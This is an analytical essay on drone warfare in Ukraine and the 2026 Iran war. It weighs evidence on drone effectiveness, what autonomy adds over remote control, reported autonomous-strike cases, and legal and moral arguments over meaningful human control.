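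Data from drone units may well overstate what drones do. Drones usually film their own attacks, unlike mines and mortars. Ukraine also rewards filmed hits with points that units can exchange for equipment, which gives them an incentive to claim as many hits as possible. And several weapons may contribute to one loss. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, wrote in War on the Rocks in 2025 that about 43% of his team's sorties hit their target, and that most of the sorties went after something another weapon had already hit.

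The production figures also conflict. The Australian Army Research Centre gives 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, but Zagorodnyuk gives only 4 million drones of all kinds for the same year. One figure may be factory capacity and the other deliveries.

Even so, the change since Biddle's essay is too large for bad data to explain. In 2023 he could plausibly assume that artillery caused 85% of Russian casualties. Three years later, a former minister attributes nearly the same share to drones, and cautious outside analysts had already estimated that drones accounted for more than half of destroyed equipment.

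### The front line at the end of 2026

An army that dominated its opponent on the ground should be able to take territory with acceptable losses. Neither army in Ukraine managed to take much territory in 2026.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, estimated that Russia captured about 1,700 square kilometres in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). That is about 0.3% of Ukraine. Russia claimed 6,500 square kilometres, which would still be only about 1%.

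Russia's advance faltered in the autumn. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that tracks the front line, assessed that Russian forces captured or consolidated about 140 square kilometres in October but lost about 167 (Pervak, Radio Svoboda). Cole (2026) reports in *Map shows Russia losing ground amid heaviest casualties since start of war* that ISW concluded Russian forces had lost the initiative in much of the theatre.

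Sources disagree about territorial gains in November. ISW gave Russia a net gain of just under 20 square kilometres, while Kostenko (2026), in the Ukrainian outlet DSnews, reported that Ukraine had regained 88. Small groups from both armies slip past each other, so it is hard to tell who holds a given field or village.

Russia suffered enormous casualties for so little ground. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites the Ukrainian General Staff's estimate that 68,104 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded that month. Divided by ISW's figure for net territory gained, that is more than 3,400 casualties per square kilometre. The casualty estimate comes from Russia's enemy, but even a quarter of it would mean more than 850 casualties per square kilometre.

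Ukraine did somewhat better but did not break through either. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that its offensives in 2026 had retaken more than 800 square kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media's *800+ Km² Retaken, Russian Plans Broken, 15 Km Underground*. Ukraine gained no ground in the last week of November. *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026), from a newsletter that maps the front in detail, considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas, the main target in eastern Ukraine, has run out of strength. It is less sure that Ukraine holds the initiative, and makes that claim for only two areas.

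Drones are probably a major cause of this stalemate, but other factors would have slowed both armies anyway. Ukraine is short of infantry, and both sides have had years to dig trenches and lay mines. The Western Front also barely moved between 1915 and 1917, when neither side had drones.

### Drones in the Iran war

The two sides in Ukraine have broadly similar weapons, so the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran is a better test of what cheap drones can do for a much weaker force.

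The stronger side dominated the air war over Iran. American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets in the first month, by the count in Boot's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, with little risk to American service members. But they could not fully protect their own bases. Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five Gulf states, as Scanlon (2026) describes in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*. In Calcara and colleagues' terms, Iran was attacking its opponent's ability to find targets.

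Iran also exploited the cost of air defence. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, while an interceptor for the American Patriot system costs around $4 million. Supply matters more than price, because factories can make drones much faster than interceptors. Each Patriot missile fired at a slow drone also leaves one fewer to stop ballistic missiles, which few other weapons can intercept. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by late July, Iran was combining attack drones with ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short. *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause* (Crissy, 2026) links a pause in the war that month to Pentagon warnings about its interceptor stocks.

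The threat from drones may also have limited what the United States was willing to try. i24NEWS's *Adapting to drone warfare* (2026) lists the danger to troops within drone range of the Iranian mainland among the main reasons given for not invading. Iran's mountains, its population of about 90 million, and American memories of the Iraq war probably also discouraged an invasion.

The United States therefore dominated one kind of fighting and avoided another. Iran's drones did not defeat American air power or protect its targets, but they helped raise the cost of continuing the war. Iran's advantage may not last. Ukrainian specialists have shared their methods for protecting American bases, and companies in several countries are racing to build interceptors for about $5,000 each, Stephen N R reports in *Iran war's new defence lesson*.

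### Why dominance became harder for both sides

On land, drones have so far made dominance harder for both sides. Lanchester's square law helps explain how a weapon that both armies have can do this. Suppose each army is four times as lethal when it defends, because its troops stay hidden while the attackers have to move in view of its drones. Whichever army attacks then needs twice as many units as the defender to break even. Gathering that many units in one place also makes them easier to find, which increases the defender's advantage further.

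Neither side has escaped this problem by keeping a technical lead. When jammers began to cut the radio links between pilots and their FPV drones, Russia fielded large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Ukraine then built its own. Zagorodnyuk reports that units often modify their drones within weeks, so an advantage in one model rarely lasts long.

At sea, drones have helped the weaker side more clearly. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but its explosive uncrewed boats and anti-ship missiles pushed most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of its main base in Crimea. Ukraine could then export grain by sea again. This comes closer than anything on land to breaking the historical pattern, though Ukraine only denied Russia control of the western Black Sea and still could not land an army in Crimea.

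Ukraine's attack on the Kerch bridge, which links Crimea to Russia, shows how much preparation a successful drone attack can require. *Ukraine Update* (Hill, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces spent weeks destroying radars, jammers and air defences before they sent waves of drones and missiles at the bridge in November 2026. They brought down a span of the road bridge on the second night. Azerbaijan had also begun its 2020 campaign by attacking defences first.

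The balance on land could still change. If one army found a cheap way to shoot down small drones in large numbers, it could gather its troops and move while its opponent could not. It would have a real lead, at least until the opponent copied the method or found a way around it.

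## What does autonomy give a commander that remote control does not?

Most of the drones in Ukraine depended on a radio link or cable to their pilots. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this connection the "tether". If jamming, a hill or the curve of the Earth cuts it, most drones crash or drift off course. Remote control also takes a lot of people. A single FPV strike typically needs three to six, including a pilot, someone to watch for jamming, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack.

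Supporters of autonomy claim that an autonomous weapon could keep working without a communications link, react faster than a person, need fewer operators, stay on watch for longer, and keep its own side's troops further from danger. Remote control already provides some of these benefits, so the case for autonomy depends on how much it adds.

### Which functions machines now perform

| Function | What the machine does | Who chooses the target | Use in Ukraine in 2026 |
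|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows a planned route, comparing the ground with stored images if satellite signals fail | A person | Routine |
| Recognition | Points out likely targets to the operator | A person | Routine |
| Tracking | Steers the drone into a target the operator has locked on to | A person | Widespread |
| Selection | Looks for a type of target and attacks one | The machine | Experimental |

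Most reports of "AI drones" describe the tracking function. With the VGI-9, a common Ukrainian system, the pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video feed and locks on. The drone then flies the final approach by itself, though the pilot can still make small corrections if the link holds. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for $50 to $100 that does much the same when the pilot flips a switch. Under the American directive, drones with either system are semi-autonomous because a person has selected the target.

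Long-range drones can divide the work the other way round. The Lyutyi, which Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, can fly parts of its route by itself, but in early 2025 a person still did most of the steering on the final approach, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

These functions spread gradually. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) reports that both armies have worked on machine vision since at least mid-2023. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. By mid-2026, *Defining Autonomy* described target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine.

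The evidence on target selection is less clear. *Defining Autonomy* states that nobody has fielded a drone that operates autonomously from launch to strike, and that Russia has come closest with its V2U, but later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, fits the more cautious statement better. It reports that until then, the two armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen.

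### When the link fails

Tracking helps because many Russian jammers protect only a small area. According to CSIS, portable jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or position, while recognition software works from about a kilometre away in combat. A pilot can therefore lock on before the drone enters the jammer's range. Tracking also helps when a hill or building blocks the signal as the drone descends, or when Ukraine's own jammers interfere with it.

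A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let *s* be the chance that the link lasts until the drone is a kilometre from its target, and *t* the chance that it then lasts for the final kilometre. Let *h* be the pilot's hit rate with a working link, and *a* the software's hit rate after the pilot has locked on. The chance of success is then:

Pilot steers all the way: *s* × *t* × *h*

Software flies the final approach: *s* × *a*

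All the numbers in the following table are invented. The pilot and the software are equally accurate, with *h* and *a* both at 60%.

| Situation | *s* | *t* | Pilot steers all the way | Software flies the final approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jammer at the target | 80% | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| No jammer | 80% | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Jamming along the whole route | 20% | 40% | 5% | 12% |

With a jammer at the target, the software raises the success rate from 19% to 48%, even though it is no more accurate than the pilot. It helps whenever *a* is greater than *t* × *h*, which is 24% here, so even a fairly poor tracker would be worth having.

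Autonomy loses this advantage if the link is reliable. When there is no jamming, or the drone is controlled through a fibre-optic cable, the software helps only if it is more accurate than the pilot.

When jamming covers the whole route, most drones lose their link before the pilot has seen anything to lock on to, so tracking software can't help. This is the main argument for letting the machine choose the target. If software needed no link and found a valid target on 70% of flights, its overall success rate would be 70% × 60%, or 42%. On the other 30% of flights, it might attack nothing, or it might attack the wrong thing and possibly kill someone, whereas a lost link usually just wastes a drone.

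The best-supported of the five advantages is that an autonomous drone can stay on target after its link fails. The mechanism is simple, and Ukrainian forces have bought more of these systems after using them in combat, but how much they help is much less certain.

### The claim that hit rates rose from 10–20% to 70–80%

Many articles report that AI has raised Ukrainian drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Breaking Defense (2025) and Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* took the figures from a March 2025 CSIS paper by Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Bondar writes that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the numbers.

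The figures are therefore estimates by well-informed people, some of whom sell the technology. They don't come from a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. They also apply only to drones with autonomous navigation, which mainly means tracking a target that a person has confirmed, so they aren't evidence about machines that choose targets.

Also, some hits will leave the tank able to fight. Operators expect the drone to land within a "reasonable radius", which probably means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

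The size of the improvement depends on the starting hit rate. The same paper reports that most FPV missions succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%. For those pilots, a rate of 70 to 80% would be an improvement of 1.4 to 2.7 times, not the three to four times in the paper's summary. Other estimates of the ordinary hit rate are also higher than 10 to 20%. Ukrinform's *Efficiency of FPV drone use by AFU, Russian forces* gives 20 to 40%, which matches RUSI's estimate that 60 to 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones miss. A good crew's hit rate might therefore come closer to doubling.

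Autonomous navigation doesn't produce high hit rates in every kind of mission, because air defences can shoot down a drone before its tracking software can help. Ukraine's long-range drones rely heavily on autonomous navigation, but only a little over 10 to 12% of them hit their targets, according to unnamed sources in RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026).

### Speed

The case for speed is strongest in defence against missiles and aircraft. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from CNAS, another Washington think tank, traces American work on automated air defence to the mass kamikaze attacks off Okinawa in 1945. Since the 1980s the army's Patriot and the navy's Aegis systems have had automatic modes for raids too large for people to handle.

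Speed can also help an attacker hit a moving target. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds between an FPV drone and its pilot. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so onboard software can follow it better than a distant pilot can. This is a reason to automate the steering, but the pilot can still choose which truck to attack.

A machine's faster reactions help little when the target is stationary or the commander has time to identify it. They also can't speed up an attack that has to wait for a person's approval. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that one Ukrainian manufacturer is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that will need people only at the last step. If that step is approving the attack, the battery can't fire faster than its operators can decide.

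### Fewer operators

If an FPV strike takes three to six people, an army short of soldiers has good reason to want each soldier to control more drones. According to Euromaidan Press, human pilots struggle to control more than five at once, while AI could control hundreds. The figure for AI is a projection. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with each other.

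So far, autonomy has done more to shorten training than to reduce the number of operators. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while learning to fly an FPV drone manually takes many hours. That gives a commander more people to choose from, though each strike may need as many operators as before.

Autonomy saves few operators if a person must check every target. If each check took a hypothetical 30 seconds, one person could approve at most 120 attacks an hour, however many drones were ready. A commander can exceed that limit by adding people, checking less carefully or letting the machines choose targets. Even then, people have to arm, launch and repair the drones.

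### Persistence

A machine doesn't get tired or bored, so it can keep watch longer than a person can. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, sat anchored in deep water and listened for submarines. When it detected a hostile one, it would release a homing torpedo. Controlling such a weapon from a distance would have been difficult.

An aerial drone's fuel or battery mostly determines how long it can keep watch. A drone that can fly for ten hours can do so under remote control, with pilots working in shifts. Autonomy lets a commander keep watch for longer only where there are too few people to do it or no link between them and the drone.

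The advantage also shrinks as the commander's information gets older. CNAS considers the risk of CAPTOR hitting the wrong target extremely low, because the deep water where it operated contained no civilian objects and friendly submarines knew which areas to avoid. A drone waiting beside a road could more easily hit the wrong target, because a bus may use the road an hour after a tank does.

Long persistence is well established for mines. For drones that choose their own targets, it is mostly a promise.

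### Less risk to one's own troops

Remote control already moves soldiers away from much of the danger without relying on machines to choose targets. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of remotely controlled ground robots and FPV drones, and no infantry. Kasapoğlu reports in *Ukraine’s Drone War* that Ukraine's General Staff has claimed ground robots can reduce casualties by up to 30%.

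Autonomy could protect drone operators, whom Russia targets. A crew that doesn't need to maintain a link could launch its drones and leave, or work from further back. This is plausible, but nobody has published figures on how many lives it saves.

Autonomy gives operators no extra protection if they are already out of reach, as they often were in Ukraine's Black Sea campaign. That campaign was Ukraine's clearest success with uncrewed weapons, and it relied on a good link between the operators and their boats. The explosive boats carried cameras and satellite links, so crews could steer them from land throughout the mission. Kasapoğlu argues that keeping people in control helped Ukraine because they could adapt to what they saw and because the boats were ready sooner than fully autonomous ones would have been.

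### The test near Bakhmut

People often cite two cases from the war in Ukraine as proof that machines now choose whom to kill. New Scientist reported the first on 10 June 2026, in an article listed by the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, who described the test at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. It had taken place about two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut.

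He said Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front in "Terminator Mode", in which people chose the area and the drones were to attack whatever they found there. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*. The attack reportedly killed at least two Russian soldiers and destroyed a truck.

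The evidence for this is weak. Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones had no video feed or other connection (quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*), so whoever counted the dead must have inferred the number afterwards, for example from another drone's footage. Such footage could show bodies and a burnt-out truck, but not necessarily what killed the soldiers or what the software had recognised. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest in the technology, since his company is building the 64-drone interceptor battery.

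The test is still plausible. Recognition software already existed in 2024, and letting it trigger an attack would have been a small technical step. Bondar's interviewees insisted in early 2025 that people made all decisions to attack, but they may not have known about a secret test or may not have wanted to discuss it.

Even if every detail is true, the test shows only that such an attack is possible, not that ten piloted drones would have done worse. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the test, which would be surprising if it had offered a large advantage with few drawbacks.

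### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

The second case has more physical evidence. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a small winged drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that Ukrainian investigators believed AI had chosen the drone's final target.

Meduza lists their reasons:

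- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars, inside the Russian drones.
- The data on a module was unencrypted. It included images of the terrain for navigation and code that, according to the investigators, listed the types of target the drone could recognise and attack.

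They concluded that operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where it was to find a propane tank by itself. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded.

The missing antennas and radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but they would also fit a drone that flew to fixed coordinates. The claim that it chose a target depends mainly on the code, which Ukrainian officials and experts have described. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, but that doesn't reveal what software they ran. The photographs show modules from two other drones, and the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

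If the investigators are right, the drone hit something on the way, which a drone with much simpler software could also have done. So the deaths don't show that the software mistook people for a propane tank. People had chosen to send the drone into a city to blow up a petrol station. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) makes the related point that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim".

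By the American definition, the drone may have been only semi-autonomous, because the propane tanks at one petrol station could count as a "specific target group" that its operators had selected, especially if they knew the tanks were there. The Bakhmut drones, which were to attack anything in an area, fit the definition of an autonomous weapon much better.

Both sides are still experimenting. Ukrainian officials say Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Fedorov, the former defence minister, has said Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea.

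### What the commander gives up

Friendly fire is a serious risk for a weapon that attacks whatever it finds. Near Chasiv Yar, the targets would have included any Ukrainian soldier who had wandered into the area. Because the two armies are intermingled along the front, a commander can't easily be sure that an area contains only enemies. Patriot and Aegis crews can quickly return their systems to human control, which CNAS considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. A commander can't retake control of a drone that has no communications link.

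People make terrible mistakes too. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes this to commanders having too much information to process, and argues that better automation might have prevented it. It also cites an analysis that traced about half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentified targets, mostly because of human error. This evidence supports giving people better tools for identifying targets more than it supports removing people from the decision.

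The enemy can also deceive the software. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS claims that AI can identify decoys that fool people, but also lists decoys among the main problems for recognition software, which developers have to keep retraining. Capturing a drone can make this deception easier. The Ukrainians apparently learned from the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia what the drones were looking for, and so what to hide or imitate.

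A mistake in software can affect every weapon that runs it. Suppose 100 pilots each see a similar tractor, and each has an independent 5% chance of mistaking it for an armoured vehicle. On average, five will attack. If 100 drones share one program instead, there might be a 5% chance that they all make this mistake and a 95% chance that none do. The average is still five, but either none or all 100 will attack. The second risk is worse for a commander because the attacks come at once and may all happen before anyone notices the problem.

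This danger follows from how software works, but the evidence from Ukraine doesn't yet include a clear case of it. Corrections spread just as widely. The developers of Zvook, a Ukrainian microphone network that detects drones, need about a week to collect enough recordings of a new drone type, and then they update every station remotely.

Finally, a commander can't recall a weapon that has no communications link if civilians arrive, the target surrenders or the government agrees to a ceasefire, so any limits have to be set before launch. The commander may also never learn what the weapon attacked.

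The Pentagon faced this problem with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small flying weapon it developed after the 1991 Gulf War to find missile launchers that hid after firing. LOCAAS could fly 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong thing. CNAS notes that a data link could have let an operator give the weapon instructions, but would have made it more expensive and given the enemy a new weakness to exploit.

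## Why would human control be needed at all?

The Pentagon gave up LOCAAS because its leaders expected the weapon to attack the wrong things. Greater accuracy would have removed that objection, but there are others to a machine that picks its own targets. Some people want human control so that someone can be held responsible for an unlawful death. Others think a person should make any decision to kill, however well a machine could make it.

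The case for human control therefore has three grounds: effectiveness, accountability and morality. If autonomous weapons began to choose targets better than people do, only accountability and morality would still support human control, because they don't depend on results.

### Effectiveness

A weapon that departs from its commander's purpose is a poor weapon because it may kill friendly troops, sink a neutral ship or be wasted on a decoy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, observe that armed forces generally have no interest in weapons they can't control. This argument for human control doesn't depend on any view about law or ethics.

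But it supports control only where control improves results. A person who must approve every attack will prevent some mistakes but miss some good opportunities because approval comes too late.

A human check can become harder to justify as software improves. In an invented example, software proposes 100 attacks, 90 of them on valid targets. An operator stops 80% of the wrong attacks, but the delay loses 20% of the valid ones. The check prevents 8 wrong attacks and loses 18 valid ones, so it is worth having if a wrong attack is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed valid one. If the software improves until 98 of its 100 proposals are valid, the same operator prevents 1.6 wrong attacks on average and loses 19.6 valid ones. The check is then worth having only if a wrong attack is more than 12 times as bad as a missed valid one.

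Ships' crews already accept this reasoning when they put a Phalanx gun in automatic mode. Horowitz and Scharre also warn that some armed forces tolerate more risk than others, and that some could accept less control to gain an advantage or keep up with a rival. A losing army would have the strongest reason to accept less control.

Effectiveness also does not restrain a commander whose purpose is criminal. A commander who orders a weapon to kill prisoners has excellent control over it if it reliably carries out the order.

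### The responsibility gap

In *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. If a pilot did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considered who might be to blame when a machine does it:

- **The programmers.** They may have warned the buyer that such things could happen, and they can't predict everything that a machine will do once it learns from experience.
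- **The commanding officer.** The officer ordered the mission. But if the machine really chose the target, it seems unfair to blame the officer for the choice.
- **The machine.** Sparrow thinks that punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.

He argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take the blame for the deaths in it. Since nobody can fairly take the blame for deaths caused by autonomous weapons, he concludes that using them is wrong. He compares them with child soldiers, who make choices their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

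Sparrow's argument applies only to a machine independent enough that its choices no longer belong to its commander, but not so independent that we could blame the machine. The drones now being tested in Ukraine are much less independent than that. They look for types of target on a list that people wrote. An officer who sends one into a busy town has taken a reckless risk, much like an officer who shells the town without checking who is there.

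Horowitz and Scharre describe a narrower accountability gap that could affect simpler weapons. A weapon that is lawful when it works properly may malfunction and hit the wrong target. People built it, tested it and sent it out, but none of them chose that target. The same can happen with ordinary weapons. If a bomb's tail fin breaks and the bomb falls on a house, it may be nobody's fault. The greater worry about autonomous weapons is that armies will describe foreseeable mistakes as malfunctions.

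### What the law expects of a commander

Criminal law can reach commanders through the orders they give, and also through what they let their subordinates do. The second route is called *command responsibility*. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must show that:

1. forces under the commander's effective command and control committed a crime;
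2. the commander knew that they were committing it or about to, or should have known in the circumstances;
3. the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop it, or to report it for investigation and prosecution;
4. the crime resulted from the commander's failure to control those forces properly.

A commander need only take measures that are within his power. In 2018 the court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had murdered, raped and looted in the Central African Republic. One reason was that the trial judges had not allowed enough for how hard it was for a remote commander to investigate crimes by troops in a foreign country.

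Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine can't commit a crime. It would cover a commander who ignored a drone operator's plan to attack a hospital. If the drone attacked the hospital without anyone intending it, prosecutors would have to examine the commander's own decision to use the drone.

A commander who sends a drone to kill civilians is as guilty as one who sends a rifleman. Carelessness is harder to prosecute because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who believed the software would probably recognise civilians might therefore escape conviction. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness as enough to convict in cases of attacks on civilians.

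The same gap exists when people control every shot. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime. General Votel, who later took responsibility for the raid in Yemen, explained that the term "war crime" usually applies to intentional acts.

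Cases like this support the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller's argument, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), that critics greatly overstate the accountability gap. He argues that soldiers and autonomous weapons don't differ significantly in terms of criminal responsibility. But the Kunduz investigators could at least question the crew and work out who had believed what. A drone that has no link to its operators and destroys itself on impact may leave much less to investigate.

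Other forms of accountability require less proof of fault. Under the Australian doctrine, commanders are accountable for what happens even if they were not at fault, and the army can remove them. A state that breaks the laws of war may owe compensation no matter which of its soldiers was to blame. Neither remedy requires that someone controlled the weapon when it struck.

The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the UN talks that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. That claim seems too strong, given these other remedies. But criminal blame is fair only if the person knew enough to foresee the harm and could have prevented it. A commander who doesn't understand a weapon, or can't limit where it goes, has a ready excuse. Accountability is therefore a good reason to insist that a particular person understands the weapon, sets its limits and keeps a record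 of both, but a weaker reason to have someone approve every shot.

The need to hold someone responsible would remain a reason for human control even if autonomous weapons got better results. If an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians as soldiers would have, the families of the dead could still reasonably ask who was responsible. But anyone who would reject the weapon because that question has no answer has to accept that more civilians would die.

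### Should a person decide to kill?

The moral objection applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former UN expert on unlawful killings whom Heller quotes, thought a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force, even if it is more accurate than people. He wanted a human to make a new decision each time.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" (JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026)). In August 2026, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", which they defined as machines autonomously targeting people (ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026)).

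Heller rejects the moral objection, along with most of the others. He argues that these weapons carry out targeting rules people gave them and don't decide anything the way a soldier does, so when one kills, the people who chose the rules have decided to kill. He thinks the critics treat machines as if they were human and have a romantic, outdated picture of war, in which soldiers kill face to face after considering what they are about to do.

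His other main argument is that critics compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps calm. Decades of psychological research show that real people are biased, tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, especially in combat. Compassion may stop a soldier from shooting, but the harm done by anger and stress outweighs that benefit. Heller expects that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers ever have. He would replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", which moves the human check to before the weapon is used.

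Heller is right that a person has made a decision, but it may have been only to attack a type of target in an area, without knowing who or what is there. Heyns wanted a person to decide about the particular case, and showing that people wrote the rules doesn't show that anyone did so.

But Heyns's standard would rule out much ordinary warfare. An artillery crew that fires at a map reference doesn't decide about each person it kills. A defender of Heyns could answer that the crew's commander judges that this bombardment is justified here and now. A commander who launches a drone that searches for hours makes that judgement longer before the strike, and it covers more possible targets. On this view, the moral objection is partly a matter of degree, and it supports limits on how long a weapon may search and how far it may travel.

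The forecast that machines will obey the law better also helps Heller's case less than it seems to. Even if software becomes better at this than an unaided soldier, an army can often give soldiers the software rather than replace them with it. It has to choose between person and machine mainly when there is no time to involve a person or no communications link. The laws of war also sometimes depend on things that are hard to write into a targeting rule, such as whether a man with his arms half raised is surrendering.

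Heller does accept one objection, that democratic governments may find it easier to go to war if machines replace soldiers and also spare civilians. Unlike most arguments for restraint, this one becomes stronger as the weapons become more accurate. Heller adds that most weapons of the past century have also made it easier to go to war, so this is really an objection to modern warfare.

### How "meaningful human control" got its meaning

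The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in a 2013 report by Article 36, a campaign group, on British policy. A year later, it was a major theme at the first UN meeting on autonomous weapons.

Part of its appeal was that nobody had defined it. Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become an empty platitude, or lead to bad policy if diplomats wrote it into an agreement without agreeing on its meaning. They found two schools of thought:

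- One regards human control as a way to make sure that people can use a weapon lawfully. A weapon that meets the existing laws of war needs no further test.
- The other regards it as a separate requirement, on a par with the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. A weapon could then obey every existing law and still be illegal.

The first school has little need for the moral objection, but the second needs it, or something like it, to explain why a weapon that already complies with the law should have to meet a further requirement.

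Horowitz and Scharre looked at how people use existing weapons and proposed three components of meaningful human control:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

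Meaningful control does not require the operator to see the target. Horowitz and Scharre think a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range still has it, although the pilot has only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. An operator who approves whatever a screen suggests would not meet the first component, despite being in the loop.

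The ten drones that Ukraine reportedly sent out near Chasiv Yar are a harder case. Someone consciously decided to launch them, but whether that person knew enough depends on what they knew about who was in the area and on how well the drones could recognise a wounded or surrendering soldier. The same launch could be acceptable over a battlefield with no civilians but not over a village.

### What the American directive requires

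The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, its officials explained that the appropriate level can vary between weapons, situations and even the functions of one weapon. They thought the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, which is largely the argument from effectiveness.

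"Judgment" also means something different from "control". A commander who studies an area and then launches a Harpy has exercised judgment but has little control over what happens next.

The phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 text requires several things of American forces:

- Developers must test weapons realistically, including against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions.
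- Operators must be able to understand the controls and the weapon's status, and have clear procedures for switching it on and off.
- If a semi-autonomous weapon loses its link, it must not start choosing new targets by itself.
- Those who authorise or operate a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.
- Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

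The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or the targeting of people, and it does not require a human in the loop or a permanent link to the weapon. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for an urgent military need. The directive is department policy, not an act of Congress, so the department can rewrite it.

People were still discussing the 2023 definitions in July 2026, when Tan argued for updating them. By then, the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons had made disagreement about the term "autonomous weapons" more pressing.

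### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC, which promotes the laws of war, would prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk and restrict the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) explains this two-tier approach.

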